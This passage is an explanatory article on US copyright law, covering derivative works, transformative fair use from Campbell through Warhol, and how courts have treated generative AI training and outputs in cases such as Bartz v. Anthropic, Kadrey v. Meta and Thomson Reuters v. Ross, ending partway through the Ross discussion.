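# Generative AI, derivative works and transformative use in copyright law

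## What are a derivative work, a transformative use and a generative model?

Copyright gives the author of a novel, song, photograph or film control over certain uses of it for a limited time. That control covers exact copies and adaptations, such as translations or film versions, which US law calls derivative works. Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, music or video on request. Developers train them on very large collections of existing works, and their output ranges from near-copies of those works to material that draws very little on any one of them. Authors, artists, publishers and record companies have sued the developers. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) puts the number of pending lawsuits at more than a hundred, most of them about training and a growing share about outputs. (Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford,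 has represented AI companies in some of these cases; A. Feder Cooper is a computer scientist at Yale.) The developers usually claim fair use, a US defence that excuses some unlicensed copying, especially copying that courts regard as "transformative".

### What the copyright owner controls

The governing statute is the Copyright Act of 1976, part of Title 17 of the U.S. Code. Section 106 gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to do or authorise six things: reproduce the work, prepare derivative works based on it, distribute copies to the public, perform it publicly, display it publicly and, for sound recordings, perform them publicly by digital audio transmission. Each right is separate, so printing unlicensed copies and selling them are both infringements, even when a different person does each.

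Section 101 of the U.S. Copyright Act defines a derivative work as a work "based upon one or more preexisting works". The definition lists examples including translations, musical arrangements, dramatisations, film versions, art reproductions and abridgments, and also covers "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted".

Two limits keep the right narrower than the words "based upon" suggest. Read literally, those words could cover almost anything, since most novels owe something to earlier novels. First, section 102(b) of the U.S. Code's copyright title excludes ideas, processes, concepts, principles and discoveries from copyright. The U.S. House of Representatives' 1976 committee report explained that others remain free to use the ideas and information in a work, because copyright attaches to the form in which the author expressed them, which lawyers call protected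 expression. Second, the committee wrote in its notes to section 106, which the U.S. Code reprints, that a derivative work infringes only if it incorporates a portion of the original in some form. The committee gave two examples that would not normally infringe, a detailed commentary on a work and a piece of programme music inspired by a novel. The composer may have taken the piece's entire mood and storyline from the novel and still not need permission.

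An adaptation therefore infringes only if it takes protected expression from a work still in copyright. Anyone may film *Pride and Prejudice*, which is out of copyright. The film-maker then owns copyright in what the film adds but gains no rights over Jane Austen's text.

### Substantial similarity

Courts decide whether a later work takes too much from an earlier one by asking whether the two are substantially similar in their protected expression. Suppose a novelist writes about a lighthouse keeper who rescues a child from a shipwreck and raises her in secret. Anyone may use the premise, which is an idea, as well as the facts about lighthouses and the book's spare, melancholy style. A second writer who borrows the premise but invents her own characters, incidents and sentences has taken nothing that copyright protects. A third writer who rewords every line and moves the story to a space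 station has probably infringed if he keeps the keeper's particular history, the order of the scenes and the turns of the dialogue. A Spanish translation clearly needs a licence, even though it shares hardly any words with the original.

No fixed number of words or percentage separates the second writer from the third, and federal courts use different tests. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, compares the works on objective criteria and then considers how an ordinary observer would respond. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, asked in a well-known music case whether the defendant had taken so much of what pleases lay listeners that the taking was wrongful. Lemley and Cooper note both tests and the underlying principle that infringement does not require identical duplication.

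*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) lists three conditions for liability over an output: access to the earlier work, substantial similarity of protected expression, and no defence such as fair use. Similarity alone is therefore not enough. Access matters because copyright forbids copying but allows coincidental resemblance. If the third writer had never come across the lighthouse novel, directly or indirectly, he would not infringe, however close the resemblance. For a generative model, a work's presence in the training data is the obvious evidence of access.

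The derivative-work right may add little to the reproduction right, since the same threshold governs both. *Nimmer on Copyright*, the leading US copyright treatise, calls it "completely superfluous". Lemley and Cooper think that is slightly overstated. A person can make a derivative work by altering a physical copy, without producing a new one. Congress also did not expressly require a derivative work to exist in a fixed form, such as a printed page or a recording, so an unrecorded ballet or improvised performance may infringe, though courts have since required something reasonably concrete. Neither exception gives an owner control over works that draw on the original without taking its expression.

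### Fair use, and two meanings of "transform"

Section 106 opens by making the owner's rights subject to later sections, and section 107 contains the exception that matters most here. CALI's *Fair Use*, a chapter in an open copyright casebook, describes it as certainly the most litigated of the statutory limits. Under section 107 of the U.S. Code's copyright title, a fair use for purposes such as criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship or research does not infringe. A court deciding whether a use is fair must consider at least four factors:

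1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Fair use is a defence, so it matters only when there is copying to excuse. The second lighthouse novelist doesn't need it, but the third does, and he would have to argue about his purpose, the amount he took and the harm to the first author's sales. Congress deliberately left the outcome open. According to the committee notes in the U.S. Code, fair use is an "equitable rule of reason" that cannot be given a general definition, and the committee did not want to freeze the doctrine during a period of rapid technological change.

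Pierre Leval, then a federal trial judge, proposed the word "transformative", which is not in section 107, as the main test for the first fair use factor in a 1990 law review article. The Supreme Court adopted the term in 1994. A use is transformative if it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. Being transformative favours fair use but does not guarantee it.

Under section 101, a work that someone has "transformed" is a derivative work, which only the copyright owner may authorise, yet under the first fair use factor, transforming a work is a reason to excuse the person who did it. Lawyers often simplify the distinction for clients. The law firm Troutman, in *California's Latest Dueling Rulings* (2025), suggested that a derivative use only adds new elements, while a transformative one adds an entirely new expression, meaning or message. This test fails on the statute's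 own examples. A film version of a novel adds a great deal of new expression, including actors, music, photography and often a changed ending, but the statute lists film versions among derivative works.

Whether a work is derivative and whether a use is transformative are separate questions, asked at different stages. The first depends on how much of the original's expression the work contains, and the second on the purpose of the taking. A parody of the lighthouse novel could be both derivative and transformative, since it has to borrow recognisable expression to mock it. An ordinary sequel is usually only derivative, and the second writer's independent novel is neither.

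That ordering removes some of the confusion, but courts must still decide how broadly to read "transformative". Almost every good adaptation has a character of its own, so if any new meaning counted as transformative, copyright owners would keep little of their right over adaptations. But parodists and critics would need permission from the people they attack if courts read the term too narrowly. The Supreme Court returned to the problem in 2023.

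The first factor also concerns a *use*, which need not produce a new work. Copying a book to index it is a use, and so is copying it to train a model. The argument over training is about the purpose of that copying, and following it requires knowing what training does.

### How a generative model works

A generative model is a very large mathematical function. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), released in a pre-publication version by the agency that advises Congress on copyright, introduces the principle with a toy model that predicts a company's sales from its advertising. The function is a straight line:

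sales = *a* × advertising + *b*

The numbers *a* and *b* begin as guesses, say 2 and 5,000. The computer compares the resulting predictions with past sales figures, measures the error and adjusts both numbers to reduce it, arriving perhaps at 50 and 7,500. A neural network, the type of function behind generative AI, can have billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, instead of two. The weights start out random, so an untrained network produces gibberish. Training means running the network on many examples and adjusting the weights slightly each time to reduce the error.

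For a language model, the training examples are passages of text, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. One of the Copyright Office's examples is a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Given the first three words, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the weights to make "people" slightly more probable after those words, and does the same for each later token in the passage. Training on other books changes the same weights in different ways; in a Lemony Snicket novel, "There are few" is followed by "sights sadder". After a vast number of adjustments, the weights encode general patterns of language. In some cases they also encode particular works closely enough for the model to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation.

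Training uses large amounts of data. The Copyright Office cites a 2022 language model that Google researchers trained on more than two billion documents, including four million books, and an image model, Stable Diffusion, trained on two billion captioned pictures. Many image models learn to predict noise instead of the next token. The developer adds random noise to captioned pictures and trains the network to predict that noise so that software can subtract it. Given pure noise and a new caption, the trained model can remove noise step by step until a new picture appears.

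To write text, the software runs the prompt through the network to get a probability for each possible next token, selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The selection usually involves chance. In Lemley and Cooper's example, the software may follow "Harry" with "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another. Each selection changes the context for the next, so two runs of the same prompt can soon diverge, even though the weights stay the same. If the software always takes the most probable token, the same prompt will in principle give the same output every time.

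The probability that a model produces one exact passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of those before it. If a model gives each of fifty successive tokens in a novel a probability of one half, that passage will appear about once in a quadrillion runs. At 99 per cent per token, it will appear in about three runs out of five. A model may thus be very likely to reproduce one book in its training data and practically certain never to reproduce another. Inspecting the model does not settle which books it will reproduce because, as Lemley and Cooper stress, even the people who build a model typically cannot say exactly what it has retained or where. Products such as ChatGPT complicate the question further because they may filter out text that the underlying model would otherwise produce.

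### Four points at which copying may occur

Whether generative AI infringes copyright is too broad a question to answer. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes the technology as a supply chain, a series of stages at which companies and users make choices with copyright consequences. Four points matter for infringement.

To build a generative model, a developer first collects data. Downloading web pages or scanning books makes copies in the ordinary sense, and the reproduction right applies whether or not the developer then trains a model on them.

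Training involves more copying, as the system reads and processes the works repeatedly. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, *US Copyright Office Issues Part 3 Pre-Publication Report on Generative AI*, the Office counts these numerous reproductions as possible infringements, along with the original acquisition. *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by another firm, Cline Williams, reports the Office's view that discarding the data after training does not change the infringement analysis.

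The weights are more contentious. If they encode a work closely enough to count as a copy of it, anyone who copies the model also copies the work, even if no user asks for it. The Copyright Office accepts that weights can be infringing copies for this reason. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cited no case in support, and report that US courts have not yet addressed the question.

At the output stage, a generated text or picture that is substantially similar to a training work may be a reproduction of it or a derivative work, and distributing or publicly displaying it may infringe further rights. Some systems also fetch documents when a user asks a question and feed them to the model. The Copyright Office analyses this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, separately.

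Fair use needs a separate analysis at each point, because the purpose, the amount taken and the effect on the market can all differ. For example, Troutman reports that in 2025 a California judge held that Anthropic's use of books for training was fair, but denied the company summary judgment on pirated copies it had placed in a central library.

### Why an output is not automatically a derivative work

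In the everyday sense of the word, all AI output is derivative, because a model's abilities come from its training data. Many authors feel that whatever a model writes is made out of their work, and some have made that view a legal claim. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors alleged that "every output" of OpenAI's language models was an infringing derivative work, and a federal court in California dismissed the allegation in 2024. In May 2026, a federal court in New York rejected a similar theory in *Justice v. Uncharted Labs*, a case against the company behind the music generator Udio.

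The claim has some support in the words "based upon", and it expresses a serious grievance, since the developers could not have built their products without the works. But Lemley and Cooper explain the dismissals by the rule that a derivative work must be substantially similar to the original in protectable expression, the same standard that applies to a copy. Dependence on the original does not meet that standard by itself. The House committee's example of programme music supports this, since the composer depended on the novel but the music incorporates no portion of it.

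*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) identifies the issue for any given output, which is whether it goes beyond general inspiration and reproduces protected expression. A generated sonnet about a toaster is not a derivative work of the thousands of sonnets in the training data unless it repeats protected expression from one of them. A generated sequel that carries over the lighthouse keeper, his history and whole scenes from the first book very probably is a derivative work, as it would be if a person had written it.

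## Where did courts draw the line before generative AI?

For some thirty years before the first generative AI cases, US courts tried to distinguish adaptations from transformative uses. Their rulings shifted back and forth, mostly over how much a new meaning given to an old work should count in the copier's favor.

### Leval's article and *Campbell*

Leval (1990), in *Toward a Fair Use Standard*, proposed a principle for fair use that he thought judges lacked. After an appeals court disagreed with two of his own fair use decisions, he found that they had followed no consistent theory. He argued that the first fair use factor should depend on whether the copying is justified, which depends mainly on whether the copier uses the borrowed matter "in a different manner or for a different purpose from the original". Repackaging the original would not meet this test, but criticising it, parodying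 it, quoting it to prove a fact or summarising its argument to rebut it could.

Leval attached two limits that courts later tended to forget. He warned that transforming the original does not give the maker of a derivative work an absolute right to it, because extensive taking can still weaken authors' incentives. He also wanted courts to examine each borrowed passage separately. As a trial judge, he had excused a biography of J. D. Salinger because the book as a whole was instructive, but he now conceded that the biographer had taken some passages from Salinger's letters merely because they made good reading.

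The Supreme Court adopted Leval's term "transformative" in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had asked for a licence to parody Roy Orbison's 1964 ballad "Oh, Pretty Woman". The publisher refused, and the group released its version anyway. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, the Sixth Circuit held that the parody's commercial nature made it presumptively unfair and that the group had taken too much by using the "heart" of the song. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Souter wrote that commercial character is only one element to weigh, and that the lower court had paid too little attention to what a parody needs.

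A parody needs the original. A rap that mocks the ballad's innocence has to sound like the ballad for listeners to get the joke. Satire, in the Court's usage, borrows a familiar work to ridicule society or some other target. A rap about city politics could use any tune, or a new one, so the satirist has to justify taking this particular song. The distinction is less strict than lawyers sometimes make it sound, because the Court left open the possibility that a satirist could have such a justification.

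In *Campbell*, the Court sent the case back without deciding whether 2 Live Crew's song was a fair use, although the case is often remembered as a win for the group. It did so partly to get evidence about the market for derivative versions, as Balganesh and Menell (2024) point out in *Going “Beyond” Mere Transformation*. The lasting difficulty came from Souter's description of a transformative work as one that alters the original "with new expression, meaning, or message". Read alone, this wording would excuse most film adaptations, and *Brief Thoughts on Fair Use and Third-Party Harm* observes that it approached the definition of a derivative work.

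### New works that show borrowed expression to an audience

The Second Circuit resisted that reading at first. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the defendant had published *The Seinfeld Aptitude Test*, a book of 643 trivia questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*. The publisher argued that it had copied only facts, but the court held that the show's writers had invented these "facts", which made them protected expression. The court also rejected fair use, because the book repackaged the show to entertain people who already liked it. Although the producers had shown little interest in publishing quiz books, the court held that they had the right to decide whether to enter that market. *Castle Rock* thus treated a book that changed the show's format but kept its purpose as derivative rather than transformative.

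Fifteen years later the same court read fair use much more broadly. The photographer Patrick Cariou had published a book of portraits of Rastafarians in Jamaica. Richard Prince, an artist known for reworking other people's images, enlarged and tinted the portraits, painted over some of the faces and combined others into collages. He testified that he had no particular message and was not commenting on Cariou's work. In *Cariou v. Prince* (2013), the Second Circuit nevertheless held that 25 of his 30 works were fair use and sent the other five back to the trial court. It noted that Prince's crude, jarring canvases had a different aesthetic from Cariou's portraits and sold to a different class of buyer. Eight of Prince's works had sold for a total of more than $10 million, while Cariou had earned about $8,000 from his book.

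According to Heymann (2019), judges before *Cariou* compared the two works for significant aesthetic changes or considered what the second artist had meant to say. In *Cariou*, the Second Circuit relied on how the new work would appear to a reasonable observer, and it did not require the work to comment on the original. The decision gave satirists and collage artists much more freedom, but it weakened photographers' protection because a bold enough restyling could now defeat their claims.

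The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, objected the following year in *Kienitz v. Sconnie Nation*. A T-shirt company had taken a photograph of the mayor of Madison, Wisconsin, reduced it to a lime-green outline and added the words "Sorry for Partying", mocking his attempts to shut down a student street party. The court said that asking only whether a use is transformative replaces the statutory list of factors. It also said this approach could override the owner's right over derivative works, because a work that transforms an earlier one is derivative.

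The T-shirt company still won, because hardly anything remained of the photographer's own expression and nobody would buy the shirt as a substitute for the portrait. The two courts thus reached similar outcomes by different reasoning, and their disagreement mattered mainly for later cases. The *New York Law Journal*, in *‘Transformation’ of Fair Use Back to Its Section 107 Roots* (2015), described *Kienitz* as a check on two decades of transformative use. In 2016 the Second Circuit itself called *Cariou* a possible "high-water mark" and ruled that a play's use of an Abbott and Costello comedy routine was not transformative. According to Copyhype, a blog sympathetic to copyright owners, the play could have used other material instead, since the plot needed a character to lie about something and it didn't much matter what.

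In *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix* (2020), the Ninth Circuit applied the narrower approach to a mash-up. *Oh, the Places You'll Boldly Go!* put the crew of *Star Trek* into the verse and landscapes of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, and its illustrator carefully reproduced Seuss's compositions. A trial judge found the book highly transformative and ruled it fair use. The appeals court reversed. It held that the book was not a parody, because it neither made fun of Seuss nor commented on him, and that it targeted the same graduation-gift market as the original. The book was funny and added plenty of new expression, but the court treated it as the kind of crossover that the Seuss estate was entitled to license. After *ComicMix*, courts in the Ninth Circuit gave little weight to a clever combination of two works unless one shed some light on the other.

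### Copying that shows the public little or nothing

In all of those cases, an audience read or looked at the borrowed expression. Defendants have generally done better in a second line of cases, in which machines copy whole works for a technical purpose. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade copied the code on Sega's cartridges to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit held that this was fair use because Accolade had no other way to get the functional information it needed and its finished games contained almost none of Sega's code. Courts later also found fair use when search engines displayed small, low-resolution copies of photographs and when a plagiarism detector stored students' essays to compare them with new ones.

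*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) is the leading case of this kind, and Leval, by then an appeals judge, wrote the opinion. Google had scanned more than twenty million library books without asking the authors. Users could search the full text and see a few "snippets", each about an eighth of a page. Google blocked parts of every book from appearing so that nobody could piece together a usable copy. The Second Circuit held that making the books searchable was highly transformative. A reader could learn which books mentioned a subject and how often, and the snippets gave just enough context to show whether a book was worth finding. The authors argued that they alone should be able to license search, as they license translations. Leval answered that the derivative-work right covers new presentations of an author's expression, but not information about it.

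The limits on what was displayed mattered to the result. The same court also considered TVEyes, a service that recorded television news so that subscribers could search it and watch clips. It found some transformative purpose, but *Is Transformative Use Eating the World?* (Asay, Sloan and Sobczak, 2020) lists the decision among those that went against fair use anyway. The clips could run for ten minutes, long enough that the service could satisfy viewers who wanted to watch the broadcast as well as those who wanted to search it.

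*Google v. Oracle* (2021) fits the technical line less well. Google copied 11,500 lines of Java code word for word to build Android, its operating system for phones (Lunney, 2025). Unlike Accolade, it kept the copied code in the finished product. Programmers use these lines as labels to call up standard functions, so reusing them let programmers apply what they already knew in a new environment. The Supreme Court held that this was fair use as a matter of law. It also stressed that such code is further from the core of copyright than a novel or a film, which makes the decision an uncertain guide for cases about either.

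The two lines of cases require courts to compare different things. When the use is a new work for an audience, both works are expressive, and the court asks whether they serve the same purpose. In a technical case, the machine's function is usually unlike reading or viewing, so the dispute shifts to whether the system exposes protected expression. AI companies rely on the technical cases to defend training. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, distinguished Google Books, the image search cases, *Google v. Oracle* and the reverse engineering cases in separate sections of an October 2026 court brief. Copyhype offers a principle that would join the two lines, which is that a transformative use relates back to the original by either commenting on it or producing information about it. This explains search engines and parody well but *Google v. Oracle* badly, since Android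 didn't comment on Java or provide information about it.

### How often the word decided the case

Leading cases can give a false picture of ordinary litigation, so several scholars have counted decisions. *An Empirical Study of Transformative Use in Copyright Law* (Liu, 2019) covered every reported US decision on transformative use up to the start of 2017. The doctrine figured in 90 per cent of fair use decisions in recent years. When a court found a use transformative and went on to decide fair use, the defendant won 94 per cent of the time. Liu found that a finding of transformative use overrode commercial purpose and even bad faith under the first factor.

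Asay and colleagues examined trial and appeals court opinions from 1991 to 2017, more than 400 of them according to *The Rise and Rise of Transformative Use* (2019), a post on the blog Written Description. They concluded that transformative use had come to dominate fair use analysis. Unlike the critics of *Cariou*, they thought courts should rely on the concept even more.

The 94 per cent figure shows that by 2017 a finding of transformative use almost always came with a finding of fair use, which was the Seventh Circuit's complaint. It does not show that the first finding caused the second, because a judge who has already concluded that a use is harmless has good reason to call it transformative. Beebe, who had earlier coded fair use opinions from 1978 to 2005, extended his data to 2019 and found that the first and fourth factors together still drove the test. Courts were therefore still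 considering the market, even if they often discussed it in terms of transformation.

R. Anthony Reese, a copyright scholar, reviewed the appellate decisions in 2008 and found that judges looked more to the purpose of a defendant's use than to changes in the work. He saw little danger to the derivative-work right at that point. *Cariou* increased the danger five years later. In 2015, in remarks quoted by Balganesh and Menell, Leval himself conceded that the word "transformative" had created ambiguity and that calling a work transformed does not distinguish a fair use from a derivative work.

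### The *Warhol* case

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023) arose from portraits of the musician Prince that Lynn Goldsmith photographed in her New York studio in 1981. Three years later *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to use one of them as an "artist reference" for an illustration. The licence allowed the magazine to print the illustration in its November 1984 issue, once at full page and once at under a quarter page, and granted no other rights.

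The artist was Andy Warhol. He cropped the photograph, flattened its tones, traced it and added unnatural colours, and *Vanity Fair* ran the purple version with a credit to Goldsmith. Warhol also made fifteen other prints and drawings from the photograph without her knowledge. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company, Condé Nast, paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to use an orange version on the cover of a commemorative issue. Goldsmith received no money or credit for it. *People* paid her $1,000 to use one of her photographs in its own tribute.

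The trial judge ruled for the Foundation. He thought Warhol had turned a vulnerable, uncomfortable young man into a larger-than-life icon, and that anyone would recognise the result as a Warhol. The Second Circuit reversed, saying that relying on Warhol's recognisable style would create a "celebrity-plagiarist privilege". The Supreme Court reviewed only the first fair use factor and sided with Goldsmith by seven votes to two.

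Justice Sotomayor, writing for the majority, accepted that Warhol's image could convey something the photograph did not. She reasoned that this was not enough, because sequels and film versions also convey something new and still need a licence. To preserve the owner's right over such works, a transformative use must transform the original more than is needed to make a derivative work. New meaning still matters, but only as evidence of whether the copier is using the work for a distinct purpose. This was consistent with *Campbell*, where the Court considered whether 2 Live Crew was commenting on Orbison's song even though the group had changed its lyrics, sound and genre.

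The majority then judged one use, the 2016 licence to Condé Nast. The Foundation had supplied a magazine with a portrait of Prince to illustrate a story about him. Goldsmith made part of her living by supplying portraits of Prince for the same kind of story, and by licensing photographs for artists to work from. The purposes were substantially the same, the use was commercial, and the Foundation gave no reason for needing this photograph beyond its usefulness in conveying Warhol's message. Warhol's comment on celebrity did not justify the use, because it had no bearing on Goldsmith's picture. His paintings of Campbell's soup cans were different because the company's label exists to sell soup, while the paintings comment on consumerism and the label is part of what they comment on.

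The majority judged a particular use of the picture and expressly declined to give one answer for every use. It also offered no opinion on the making, display or sale of Warhol's originals. The same orange print might be treated differently in an art magazine, beside an article about Warhol. Justice Gorsuch added in a concurring opinion that hanging it in a non-profit museum, or printing it in a book about twentieth-century art, might well point to fair use. Conversely, if the Foundation licensed a soup can painting to a soup company as its logo, the painting's new meaning would no longer do much to support fair use.

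Justice Kagan, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, thought the majority's ruling defeated the purpose of fair use. Copyright exists to encourage creative work, she argued, and artists build on existing work, so the first factor should favor someone who has made something new out of borrowed material. She read *Campbell* and *Google v. Oracle* that way, and *Google* had used Warhol's art as its example of transformative copying. She asked readers to imagine a magazine editor choosing between the photograph and the silkscreen. The editor would care which one ran, because the two pictures look different and convey different things about their subject. In her view, the majority had let a licensing transaction override those differences. Requiring payment can also let copyright owners block new work, since they may ask too much or refuse a license, as Orbison's publisher did in *Campbell*.

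The majority replied to the editor example that a buyer's preference cannot be enough to satisfy the first factor. A magazine might prefer an unauthorised sequel to the original story, and if that were enough, every derivative work that anyone wanted would pass. Kagan answered that the fourth factor already protects novelists from unlicensed films, and that the majority's own test might help the film-maker, who sells a different product to different buyers in a different market. The majority denied this, saying that a new market is not by itself a new purpose.

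The majority has the stronger argument on adaptations. Adapting a work into a film is what brings the film within the owner's right, so it can hardly also count as a reason to excuse the film every time. Kagan's criticism is stronger against the way the majority described the purpose. The two uses share a purpose if it is described as "illustrating a magazine about Prince with a portrait of Prince", but not if it is described as "showing what fame does to a person". The majority considered a more specific description and found the remaining difference too small, but it gave later courts no rule for choosing how specific to be.

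Scholars disagree about how settled the law now is. Balganesh and Menell consider the conflict between the two meanings of "transform" resolved, though they acknowledge that the Court's test closely resembles one they proposed in a brief supporting Goldsmith. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use* (2023), predicted a decade or more of renewed fighting over the doctrine.

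### Applying the test to a new work

Suppose a new work takes enough protected expression to need an excuse. After *Warhol*, a court considering the first factor would work through roughly these questions:

1. What exactly is the challenged use? Painting a picture, exhibiting it and licensing it for a magazine cover are separate uses, and one may be fair when another is not.
2. What is the original normally for, and does this use serve substantially the same purpose? The original's purposes include those of the adaptations its owner would ordinarily license. New meaning helps only so far as it shows a different purpose.
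3. Is the use commercial? The closer the two purposes are, the more this counts against the copier.
4. Does the copier have a reason for taking this work in particular? Criticising or parodying it is the clearest reason, and technical necessity, as in *Google v. Oracle*, can be another. Finding the work attractive or convenient is not enough.

Balganesh and Menell would put the fourth question first and require an independent justification for any fair use claim. The opinion seems a little less strict. The majority said that a distinct purpose is itself a justification in the broad sense, and that a copier does not always have to target the original. An independent justification matters most when the copy and the original have overlapping purposes.

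A court still weighs the other three factors, so a parodist can win on purpose and lose by taking more than the parody required.

If a studio films the lighthouse novel, adds a score and changes the ending so that the keeper gives the child up, it needs a licence, however good the film is. The use is commercial, the film tells the same story for the same kind of enjoyment, and the studio chose the story because it is a good one. If a novelist instead retells the events in the child's voice and presents the keeper as a kidnapper, to expose what the first book sentimentalised, she has a strong claim on the first factor, provided that she borrows what she needs for the criticism and doesn't copy whole chapters because they read well. Her book resembles *The Wind Done Gone*, a novel that inverts the romantic picture of the slave-owning South in *Gone with the Wind* and that the majority in *Warhol*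 cited as an example of targeting. Another writer reuses the keeper, the child and most of the scenes to attack present-day immigration policy. His message may be new and important, but he could have delivered it with characters of his own. Unless he can explain why he needed these ones, the first factor will probably go against him.

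## If training is transformative, are the outputs covered too?

A ruling that training is transformative does not cover what the model later generates, because courts judge each use separately. Suppose a developer trains a model on the lighthouse novel and millions of other books, and a court finds that training to be fair use. If the model then reproduces three chapters for a customer, that is a new copy and needs its own defense. A customer who asked for a parody might have a defense, but it would depend on how the parody comments on the novel, not on the purpose of training.

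Outputs affect the ruling on training, however, because judges infer the purpose of the copying partly from what the finished system does. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) counted two US district court decisions that found training a language model on books highly transformative and ultimately fair. (Sag is a law professor at Emory University who has written about copying by machines for more than fifteen years.) In both cases, the authors who sued had little or no evidence that the model gave their text to users. In a third case, the developer of an AI search tool lost even though the tool's outputs did not infringe.

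### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. It kept the files in a permanent central library and selected books from it for training. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled on these uses separately.

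Alsup found the training "exceedingly transformative". Anthropic had copied the books to build a system that writes new text, not to supply the books themselves. He compared the model to an aspiring writer who learns from earlier authors without setting out to replace them. The plaintiffs objected that training captured the creative elements of their work. Alsup answered that people have always absorbed the themes and style of the books they read, and that nobody expects them to pay each time they draw on a book.

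The comparison with a reader is open to challenge, because reading a book does not involve copying it, and Anthropic copied each selected book several times to make a working file, clean it and convert it into tokens. The ruling rests more firmly on the absence of infringing outputs. The authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their work, and Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and its users to prevent that. Alsup accepted, for the purposes of the motion, the authors' contention that the trained models retained compressed copies of their books, but this did not change the result because none of that text reached the public. He compared the filtering to the limits Google had placed on its snippets, and noted that the authors could bring a different case if infringing outputs ever appeared.

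Alsup therefore had no need to decide whether training would still be fair if Claude regularly reproduced the books.

Alsup treated the library as a separate use. Scanning a purchased book and destroying the paper copy was fair, because it replaced one copy with a more convenient one and Anthropic did not pass the files to anyone else. Anthropic argued that the later training justified downloading pirated copies, but keeping them was not fair, since it had kept the books in a general library whether or not it ever trained on them. Alsup also doubted that any developer could show it needed to download books from a pirate site when it could have bought them. He left the claims over the pirated copies for trial, and Anthropic later settled them.

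### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a suit by thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman. Meta had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train Llama, a family of language models whose weights it releases to the public.

On the first factor, Chhabria called Meta's use highly transformative because Llama and the books serve different purposes. People read the books for entertainment or education, while Meta copied them to build a tool that can edit an email, translate a passage, write a skit and do many other things. The use was also plainly commercial, since Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years.

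Chhabria described training as the repeated prediction of missing words, which is quite unlike reading a novel, and he criticised Alsup's comparison of training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. The two judges agreed on the first factor, but for partly different reasons. Because Chhabria did not rely on a comparison with human readers, his reasoning would still hold if a later court decided that software does not "learn" in any sense that matters to copyright.

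The plaintiffs argued that Llama merely repackaged their books. Repackaging had defeated *The Seinfeld Aptitude Test*, but the evidence did not show it here. Even when Meta's expert used prompts designed to make the models repeat their training data, no version of Llama produced more than about fifty words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' own expert did not get it to reproduce any significant share of the books either. Chhabria concluded that Llama could not generate enough of the books' text to matter.

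This finding concerned only the plaintiffs' books. Because models retain some books far better than others, the same test on a different author's work might have produced a different result. Chhabria stressed that his decision bound only the thirteen plaintiffs and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful in general. He thought market dilution could defeat fair use in many cases, even when the purpose was highly transformative, but the plaintiffs had not offered meaningful evidence of dilution.

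The judges also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria considered the downloads together with the training they served, while Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use. Sag takes a position close to Chhabria's in his brief, arguing that acquisition from unsavoury sources is relevant to the fourth factor but is not a separate use. The Copyright Alliance argues that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. If downloading is a separate use, a developer can win on training and outputs and still owe damages for how it built its collection.

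### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, publishes court opinions with headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with relevant passages from opinions.

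The appeals court's opinion, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes how Ross trained its software. A contractor called LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions. The writers labelled the passages "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". They used thousands of headnotes to write the questions. For example, if a headnote stated that a landlord who accepts late rent gives up the right to evict for lateness, a writer could turn it into a question. The "great" answer was most often the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross converted the memos into machine-readable form and trained its software to recognise which passages answered which questions.

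Users never saw the headnotes. The tool showed them excerpts from a collection of about ten million public-domain opinions and generated no new text.

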